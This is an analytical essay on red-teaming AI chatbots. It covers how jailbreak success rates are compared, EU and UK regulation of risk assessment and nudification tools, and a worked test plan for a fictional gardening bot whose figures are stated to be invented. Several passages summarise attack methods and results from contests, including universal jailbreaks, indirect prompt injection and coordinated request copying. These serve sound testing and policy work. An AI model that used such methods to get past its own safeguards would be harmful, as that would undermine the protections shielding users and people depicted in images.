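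Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists the areas its harmlessness tests cover: the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. It also discloses that the safeguards now let all users search source code for security flaws, which is useful to anyone planning a test. The summary result is less useful because it only compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, finding that they performed about equally well. Readers have to look up the older model's results to learn how well that was.

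### Why two success rates seldom compare

Franco's study shows how hard it is to compare even three models from one company. The study tested each model with the same 7,826 harmful requests and two types of attack. In a search attack, the attacking model could revise its request after seeing the target's replies. In a one-shot attack, it reworded the request once without seeing any reply. An attack normally counted as successful if at least four of five judges called the reply harmful.

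| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking model | Older | Older | Newer |
| Search attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot attack | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both, if one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search attack, counting only those attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

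When the results of both attacks are combined, Fable 5.1 looks three times as easy to break as Fable 5. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model, which may account for some of the difference. Franco argues that a better attacker should have improved both types of attack about equally, whereas the success rate rose eighteenfold for one-shot attacks and less than doubled for search attacks.

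That argument is weak. A one-shot attack depends entirely on the wording of a single request, while a search gives a poor attacker more chances, so a better attacker could change the one-shot rate much more. The fall in the child-safety rate is stronger evidence that the target itself changed, because a better attacker wouldn't make a model look safer. Franco claims only that Fable 5.1 is less robust overall, not that the size of the gap is reliable. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show whether the target changed.

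In the table, Fable 5 gave no reply to about 44% of the attempts. Among attempts that did get a reply, the search attack worked on Fable 5 almost as often as on Opus 4.8. An empty reply does stop an abuser, but a later version that replied more often might lose most of Fable 5's advantage. The results also depend on how many judges must agree, because Opus 4.8 becomes the easiest of the three to break if one judge's opinion is enough.

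Studies also count attempts differently. Suppose 2% of single messages get the shop's bot to break a rule, and testers send 50 independent messages for each of 100 forbidden goals. They could report a success rate of 2% per message or about 64 of the 100 goals achieved, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.64. Wallace and colleagues use both kinds of measure in different experiments, so the figures from those experiments are not directly comparable.

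VentureBeat compared Anthropic's report of stopping 96% of prompt injections in tool use with an outside finding that about 20% of injections worked on GPT-5. It acknowledged that the measures and methods differed, but still took the gap as a sign that Anthropic's products were better protected. They may be, but two figures measured in different ways can't establish that.

Even one company's results may not be comparable over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder safeguard tests, and for Sonnet 5 Anthropic updated its tests of long conversations to keep up with attackers. Both changes make the tests more realistic, but a model with the same score as its predecessor may be better, unless the company runs the new test on both.

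### Security theatre

In "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues criticized red-teaming as too loosely defined. If the term can mean almost anything, saying that a model was red-teamed may reassure the public without telling them much.

Later work partly answers these complaints. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each operation by the system, the person the testers imitate, the methods, the weakness and the resulting harm. Zhou and colleagues also specify the starting state and the evidence that would prove success, which makes their scenarios more exact. Both teams test whole applications, which answers the complaint that a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe product. Wallace and colleagues define their threat model clearly enough that readers can see what GPT-Red doesn't cover.

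Each team still makes these design choices for itself. In 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues listed standardisation as an open question and warned that a single framework is often too restrictive. In July 2026 Shen and colleagues declined to compare published success rates because the judges, criteria and model versions differed. Researchers now know how to define a test precisely, but a company can still report a flattering percentage from "red-teaming" without saying what it tested.

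A precise definition doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results. OpenAI's own paper says red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks testers find.

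## What the law requires of testers and forbids them

Laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom require certain companies to assess, before releasing a new feature, how people might misuse it. Laws also restrict the testing itself, because producing a sexual image of a child can be a crime even if the tester only wants to know whether a chatbot would refuse.

### Assessment before release

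Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies only to very large online services, such as the biggest social networks and search engines. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes these as having at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. These services must assess the systemic risks that arise from their design and related systems, or from how people use them, including harm to privacy, human dignity and the rights of children. They must repeat the assessment every year and before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on these risks.

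X is one of these platforms. A button that lets anyone alter a stranger's photograph in public looks like such a function, although Article 34 doesn't define a critical impact. The kitchen shop is far too small to fall under the article, but the social network where its bot answers comments may be large enough.

The assessment must also consider intentional manipulation of the service, "including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation". PPC Land's *Systemic risk* gives bot networks and inauthentic accounts as examples, so one person running a thousand accounts clearly counts. The people who copied one another's requests to Grok are harder to classify, because most of them seem to have been real users pressing a button X provided. But Article 34 also covers risks from ordinary use, and platforms have to consider how fast and widely illegal content could spread. A platform therefore can't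 ignore users who copy one another just because none of them used a fake account.

Article 34 doesn't specify how to investigate any of this, so one platform might test a new feature with fifty accounts while another might just write a paragraph about bots.

The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar rule, though its threshold sounds lower. Services under the Act must update their assessment of illegal content before any significant change, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* points out that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornography, so many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside it.

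### The investigations into Grok

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in January 2026 to examine whether it properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them in the EU. The case was still open in early December, so the Commission's concerns remain unproven.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a possible risk. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission has yet to rule on her reading of the law.

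X may have assessed the image-editing button before releasing it, despite the gap in the annual reports. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) notes that platforms also write separate reports before they launch new functions. X added the button in late December 2025, so a yearly report could easily have missed it. The duty to assess new functions before release is meant to cover such cases.

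The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026. In an October update, Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, let users report it and decided what to do about those reports. It had not yet decided whether X had complied. If it has reasonable grounds to believe X failed to comply, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision.

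Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom narrowed the case that month to illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* says the regulator made no findings on the duties it dropped and may return to them, so X can't claim to have been cleared on those duties. Ireland's data protection authority has opened a separate inquiry into the images, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*.

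### What the nudification ban asks of a chatbot

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

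A general chatbot that can make such images isn't automatically illegal. Its developer breaks the ban if both of these conditions hold:

- The images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical changes to the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

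The developer must account for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around the safeguards. The Omnibus's introductory text adds that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. A developer can hardly demonstrate this without testing, and the tests must include known jailbreaks as well as plain requests. The developer also needs a way to turn users' reports into fixes and new tests.

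People will probably argue over what counts as "reproducible", because the Omnibus gives no number. A request that works one time in two is plainly reproducible. If it works one time in 10,000, someone typing for an evening couldn't reproduce the result, but someone with a script could. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

The ban excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so it probably wouldn't cover many of the bikini pictures of adults that Grok made. A developer that tested only for breaches of the ban could approve a chatbot that edits photos of strangers to show them in their underwear. Other laws may still forbid such pictures, and the developer can forbid them in its own rules.

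Outsiders have trouble checking whether a company complies. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. Their safeguards, if they had any, could not be verified. For an AI system inside a very large platform, regulators are supposed to start with the platform's own risk assessment and audits under the Digital Services Act, so they have very little to work with if the platform left the chatbot out of its assessment.

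### Adversarial testing of the largest models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives these developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks.

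These duties fall on the company that makes the model. A kitchen shop that rents a model can expect its supplier to have tested for help with weapons, but not for refunds outside the shop's policy or insults on its comments page. The supplier has never seen the shop's refund tool. The shop should ask which tests the supplier ran and run the remaining tests itself.

### Tests that may be crimes

Testers normally show that a safeguard fails by getting the chatbot to produce the forbidden output. When that output is a sexual image of a child, producing it may be a crime. In the UK, for example, it is an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including a computer-generated one that looks like a photograph. A tester who gets such an image past the filter has made it, and good intentions may not protect them.

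The EU ban's rule on child sexual abuse material doesn't apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had a legitimate reason to act. The introductory text of the Omnibus gives red-teaming to check compliance with the ban as an example. But because the exception depends on national law, a developer has to check the law in each country where it has testers.

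In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. The proposal left the conditions to later regulations. A developer shouldn't assume that its testers are legally protected until it holds an authorisation that covers the people, the system and the kind of test.

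Without legal authorisation to test whether a chatbot will produce sexual images of children, a developer can still test a broader rule. If the chatbot is meant to refuse all sexual images, testers can check this with fictional adults. A pass would show that the general refusal works for adults, but not that the chatbot recognises a child. The developer should record that gap in the scope and ask an authorised organisation to test it. The scope should also say what testers must do if an illegal image appears by accident, because saving it as evidence or sending it to a colleague may be a further offence. A lawyer has to write those instructions before the test begins.

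Images of real adults are easier to deal with. The ban has no similar exception for testing, but it doesn't apply if the person has given specific and explicit consent. A tester can therefore use photographs of adults who know exactly what the chatbot may do to their pictures and have agreed to it, but not a celebrity's photograph taken from the internet.

### Researchers without permission

A company's own testers have its permission, but an outside researcher who tries to jailbreak its chatbot usually breaks the terms of use and risks losing her account or even being sued. Cross-account monitoring may make losing an account more likely, because a research team that sends variations of one attack from several accounts looks much like an organised group of abusers.

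Outsiders can find important failures, however. After Grok's makers announced restrictions, Reuters tested them and found that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research or suspend their accounts for it. One objection is that abusers who get caught will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers, and that protection should depend on following rules for reporting flaws. This would exclude most pranksters, but perhaps also talented amateurs whom no such body knows.

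Companies that sign the EU's code of practice similarly agree not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. This promise applies only to the largest models. No company can promise immunity from prosecution, so a safe harbour doesn't help anyone who produces an illegal image.

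### Better tests or more paperwork?

Supporters can argue that these duties widen the scope of testing. A company in a hurry has to consider fake accounts and deliberate abuse before it launches a risky function. If it doesn't, it may have to explain why to a regulator later.

Critics reply that companies will produce documents about familiar harms and change little else. X's reports support this criticism. Vergnolle quotes one in which X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item". Listing the harm did not lead X to consider Grok. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that TikTok's risk report had eight pages on elections and public debate. The Commission still opened proceedings against TikTok over suspected coordinated manipulation around Romania's annulled presidential election.

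Practice doesn't seem to be improving quickly. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compared two rounds of platforms' reports on risks to elections and public debate and found no substantive progress in how the companies understood or addressed those risks. In the UK, many assessments may never reach the regulator, because a company has to submit one only if Ofcom formally asks for it, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*.

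Regulators can check whether a company's risk assessments are adequate, but the process is slow. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had not adequately analysed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission also said that Meta had no adequate measures to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk. Meta can still contest these findings. The proceedings began in April 2024 and took two and a half years to reach this stage, and a chatbot may go through many versions in that time.

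There is some evidence that outside checks work. While investigating X, Ofcom gathered evidence about how the service behaved and discovered that accounts without a verified adult user could still see some pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X then fixed the problem. These laws could plausibly lead companies to test more widely, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

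The critics are right about annual lists. The duty to assess a function before release is more promising because it focuses on what has changed, and the nudification ban goes further by requiring safeguards that demonstrably work. Regulators could strengthen both by asking for the scope of the tests along with the assessment. The words "low risk item" are hard to dispute on their own. A record of which version of Grok's image editor X had tested, from how many accounts and with what results, would have shown whether anyone had tried it.

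## A worked scope for a public reply bot

Such a record could begin with a scope for Pip, a bot that a social network for gardeners plans to release. The network, the bot and all figures about them are invented. Members can tag Pip under any public post, and it answers in the thread. It identifies plants in photographs and edits pictures on request. Each month the network trains it further on members' ratings.

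### Dividing 2,000 hours

The scope covers the version the network intends to release, including its filters. Testers work on a private copy of the network and open their accounts through the normal sign-up page. Pip fails a test if it publishes something that breaks one of its written rules, or if it refuses a request from a prepared list of harmless ones.

People can influence Pip through six features: typed requests, the thread it reads before answering, the photographs it looks at, image editing, its search of members' profiles, and training on ratings. The scope lists eight harms and five kinds of user, from one persistent prankster to an operator with many accounts. Testing every combination means 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 cells. The team has 2,000 tester-hours, and dividing them evenly gives each cell 8 hours and 20 minutes, enough for fifty ten-minute conversations. If none of the fifty produces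 a failure, the failure rate in that cell could still be as high as 6%. The network could accept that rate for swearing, but not for pictures that undress its members.

The team sets aside 500 hours for tests with groups of users and 300 for repairs and retests. It divides the other 1,200 among the harms according to how bad each would be. To measure this, the team scores each harm from 1 to 3 for severity, reach (how many people could see or suffer it) and permanence (how hard it is to undo), then multiplies the three scores. The scores and hours in the table are invented.

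| Harm | Severity | Reach | Permanence | Product | Hours if divided evenly | Hours by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a child | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 150 | 270 |
| Sexual image of a real adult | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 150 | 270 |
| Someone's home address | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 150 | 180 |
| Mass mockery of one person | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 150 | 120 |
| Dangerous advice, such as eating a poisonous berry | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 150 | 120 |
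| Hate speech | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 150 | 120 |
| False claim about a product | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 150 | 90 |
| Swearing | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 150 | 30 |

The testers also decide how to divide the hours for each harm among its cells. For sexual images of adults, they put 200 of the 270 hours into image editing, or 40 hours for each user case. That allows 240 conversations per cell, and if all are clean, the upper limit falls from 6% to about 1.25%. Swearing gets only one hour per cell, or six conversations. Six clean conversations leave an upper limit of nearly 40%, but if Pip swore in half of its conversations, the testers would have a 98% chance of seeing it at least once in six.

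The hours depend heavily on how the team combines the scores. If the team added them instead of multiplying, swearing would get about 102 hours and sexual images of adults about 183, which is close to an even division. Multiplying suits a team that thinks a harm that is bad in all three respects is much worse than one that is bad in only one, and the scope should state that judgement. The ranking also ignores how likely each failure is. After what happened with Grok, the team could reasonably give image editing still more time.

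### What the scope leaves out

The network writes down five exclusions, with a reason for each:

- Testers don't ask for sexual images of children, because producing one may be a crime. They spend those 270 hours checking that Pip refuses all sexual images, using fictional adults. An organisation with legal authorisation tests the rest, and the release waits for its result.
- They test only in English, because the team speaks nothing else. Until someone tests other languages, Pip won't edit pictures for people who write in them.
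- They simulate one month of ratings, although harm could build up over a year. Staff will compare each later version with the first.
- They don't try to break into the servers, because another company is doing a penetration test.
- They ignore misuse that combines Pip with other companies' chatbots, because the network can't see it. Nothing covers this gap.

Polish is worth testing even though few members may write in it, because anyone whose request is blocked in English can try another language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), published by a Singaporean government agency, describes a three-hour contest held in January 2026. More than 80 invited testers from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from seven applications, which were built in English and then adapted to a language of each tester's region. Everyone found at least one secret in each language, and six people found them all.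 For one class of attack, 22% of attempts succeeded in English and 53% in the regional languages. For another class, 38% succeeded in English and 26% in the regional languages. A good result in one language is therefore weak evidence about another.

Testers' instructions can also leave things out. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They gave 45 versions of real instructions to a language model, which made 22,500 attacks on five other models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a whole domain of harm or one specific harm than when they named something between the two. Human testers may respond differently, but instructions also limit which harms anyone looks for, so Feffer and colleagues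 call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery". The network attaches its instructions to the scope, and gives half the testers a broad instruction and half a specific one.

### Three tests with groups

The 500 hours set aside for groups go to three tests that single-prompt testing can't replace. As before, the numbers of people and the thresholds are invented.

| Test | Measure | Stopping rule | Result that blocks release |
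|---|---|---|---|
| Forty testers work in eight groups of five, and four of the groups have a shared channel (200 hours) | Minutes between a group's first success and the success of its third member | Five hours | In any group with a channel, the third member succeeds before staff could have blocked the request |
| Fifty of 1,000 accounts give hostile ratings or write hostile posts (150 hours) | Change in the replies that untouched accounts get | 1,000 questions to each trained version, and 300 threads | The team can't rule out a rise of one percentage point in false answers, or Pip writes one hateful reply |
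| Three hundred ordinary members copy one borderline request (150 hours) | Number of edits of one person's photograph that Pip publishes | Everyone has sent the request, or the person pictured asks to stop | More than ten edits appear before a safeguard stops them |

In the first test, testers use a harmless stand-in, a rule that Pip must never put a party hat on anyone. If they passed around a working request for sexual pictures, they would create the harm the network wants to prevent. The network has to enforce the party hat rule with the same kind of training and filters as the real one, or it will learn little about sexual edits from the result.

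Suppose that in the four groups with a channel, the third member succeeds 9 to 20 minutes after the first. In two of the four groups without one, the third member takes more than 90 minutes, and in the other two the third member never succeeds. If the channel made no difference, the chance of the four groups with a channel being the fastest would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four groups out of eight. Staff needed 40 minutes to block a request in a drill, so Pip fails. The network has to block requests faster or make successes harder to copy, for example by sending edited pictures to the requester privately.

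For the second test, fifty accounts approve every reply that claims an invented plant, the silver bramble, is safe to eat. The team trains one version of Pip on all the ratings and another without the hostile ones. Accounts that haven't rated any replies then ask both versions about the plant. If false answers rise from 1% without the hostile ratings to 4% with them, the difference is 3 percentage points, give or take about 1.4, and Pip fails. If both versions give false answers 1% of the time, the margin of error is about 0.9 points, so Pip just passes. With only 100 questions to each version, the margin would be almost 3 points and Pip couldn't pass.

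Two versions can also differ by chance, because training has random elements. The team should train a second version without the hostile ratings to measure how large these chance differences are. To test the effect of hostile posts, the team runs each of the 300 threads twice, once with an abusive opening post and once without. If Pip fails only the ratings test, the network can still release it with training on ratings switched off.

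In the last test, an adult volunteer posts a photograph of herself, and 300 members ask Pip to make her look drunk. She has agreed to this and can end the test at any time. Pip's rules allow such a joke between friends, so a tester who sent the request once would record no failure. Suppose Pip publishes 240 versions in twenty minutes. As with Grok, a daily limit per account would not help, because the requests come from many accounts. The network could have Pip stop after making five edits of a person's photograph for other people, then ask that person whether it may continue.

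### What larger crowds have added

Public contests attract far more people than the network can hire. At an early one, held at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations in two and a half days, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Participants submitted 6,384 of these conversations as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702. That is about 42% of submissions and 15.5% of all conversations, the latter being the rate given in Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024).

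Participants chose their own topics, and coverage was uneven. Extracting a hidden credit card number drew 2,350 conversations, while overcorrection, in which a model treats similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently, drew 191. An even split among the 21 topics would have given each about 832. Success rates also varied. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions on faulty maths and 45% of those on false legal information.

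The overall rate is a poor guide to any one product. Some of the eight models had little safety training while others came with extra safeguards, according to the organisers' summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

When the contest returned in 2024, participants had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad reply, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*. Findings that meet this standard are more useful but take longer to judge, and *To Err is AI* (2024) lists the judges' workload among the event's six main challenges. The gardeners' network also has to pay for the time spent reading findings.

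In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by new filters. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants got past at least one question, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked for every question.

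Nobody had won the seven-day challenge after five days, so if it had ended then, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that there were no winners. An earlier test, in which 183 invited people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, found no universal jailbreak. But that test used a stricter prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the two results don't show that the public is better at jailbreaking than invited testers.

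A larger contest, held in March and April 2025, tested AI agents. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports nearly 2,000 participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, with more than 60,000 successful.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest in which participants planted hostile instructions where an AI agent would read them. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so these rates are probably higher than real attackers would achieve.

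Successes in this contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts and didn't level off, so a longer contest would probably have found more. This is a reason for Pip's testers to use all their planned hours even if they find no failures in the first half. They can end a round early if they find a serious failure, since the network has to repair Pip anyway.

The results also depended heavily on a few skilled people. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models, and four of those families each came from a single person. Successful attacks were often worth copying, since at least half worked on the Claude and GPT models when the researchers sent them to the same model again. That rate is far above *PrompTrend*'s rates for jailbreaks from online communities, probably because every attack here had already worked at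 least once.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the data, argues that contests show how defences hold up against people who keep adapting. That seems right, but contests are a poor test of how attackers share what they find. IMDA forbade its testers to collaborate or share their findings, and Anthropic offered prizes to the first people to succeed. A contestant who wants the money has reason to keep a discovery secret, while a prankster on a forum gains attention by posting it. Even a contest with thousands of entrants therefore couldn't replace the network's test, which has forty people and a shared channel.

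### Opening Pip in stages

Suppose Pip passes all its tests but still makes a sexual picture of a real person once in 50,000 requests. The network first opens Pip to 1,000 volunteers who have agreed to let others edit their pictures. They send 10,000 requests, which have only an 18% chance of revealing the failure. Next, the network opens Pip to 20,000 of its two million accounts, which send one request a day each for ten days. Those 200,000 requests have a 98% chance of revealing the failure, but would produce an average of four such pictures if nobody intervened. A full release would bring two million requests and about forty such pictures a day.

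A staged release normally limits who can use a bot, but those users can still harm people outside the release. One of the 20,000 users could ask Pip to edit a photograph of a neighbour who has never heard of it. During the early stages, Pip should therefore edit only pictures of people who have opted in, so that the four pictures would at least show people who had accepted some risk.

If the network picks 20,000 accounts at random, those users will seldom see one another's requests and will have little chance to copy them. Opening Pip to a few whole gardening clubs would better test whether users copy one another. Even then, members of an outside forum may ignore the bot until everyone can use it, so a stage with little abuse is weak evidence about how they will behave after that.

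The network sets the conditions in advance. If Pip produces one sexual picture of a real person, the network switches off image editing for everyone within the hour. If Pip writes more than ten hateful replies in 200,000 requests, the network returns it to the previous stage. A new stage begins only after the planned number of requests. The head of safety makes these decisions, and the manager in charge of the launch can't overrule her or change the limits halfway through.

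### Who bears the cost of learning in public

Supporters of staged release can argue that it is part of testing, because some misuse appears only with real users. Microsoft's Peter Lee said much the same after Tay. Evidence from chatbots built by teachers partly supports this argument. Xiao and colleagues found that real use revealed adversarial requests that most builders had not tried, as well as hidden messages and timeouts that had never appeared in the builders' own tests. They recommend that future builders base their test categories on what earlier users did.

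The opposing argument is that releasing a bot to find out how people will abuse it is unfair, because the company is experimenting on people who never volunteered. Testers agree to take part and are usually paid. A woman whose photograph a stranger alters is harmed without having agreed or been paid, so that the company can learn, and she may not even have an account.

A few paid testers could probably have found the main failures of the teachers' bots and of Grok's image editing, so the claim that only real users could have revealed a failure also deserves some suspicion. Developers can sometimes learn from the public without releasing a product. Anthropic let thousands of strangers attack a separate demonstration before it used the filters in its own products. Somebody who broke through might still have obtained dangerous information, but the demonstration didn't put anyone's photograph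 or address at risk.

Supporters can fairly reply that any release exposes somebody to some risk, and that monitoring is necessary however good the tests were. A network that demanded certainty would never release Pip, and would probably have to stop members from posting photographs too. These points justify watching for failures after release, but they don't justify skipping a test that could have found those failures earlier.

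For Pip, the argument for learning in public is strongest for swearing and needless refusals. The person who sees the failure has usually chosen to use the bot, the network can fix it within a day, and slang changes too fast for tests to keep up. Hate speech is a harder case because, although testers can't anticipate the new insults that will appear after release, the people who read them in a thread didn't ask Pip anything. A small release stage with quick deletion seems acceptable if testers have already tried the well-known insults.

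The fairness argument is much stronger for sexual pictures and home addresses. These harms often fall on outsiders, nobody can fully undo them, and testers can look for them with the help of consenting adults and invented addresses. The argument also applies to dangerous advice, even though the victim may be a user, because someone who chooses to ask Pip about a berry has not consented to being harmed by the answer.

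Only real members can supply realistic ratings in large numbers, but the network doesn't have to expose them to an untested bot trained on those ratings. It can collect ratings for three months, train a private copy of the bot on them, and question that copy about plants and products before anyone else uses it.

Both arguments apply to some misuse. A man might use Pip's profile search and knowledge of plants to work out from garden photographs where his former wife now lives. Testers may well miss the particular clues he would use, so perhaps only real use would reveal the danger. But it would be wrong for the network to wait until he finds her. If it can't make the search safe against people like him, it should release Pip without the search.
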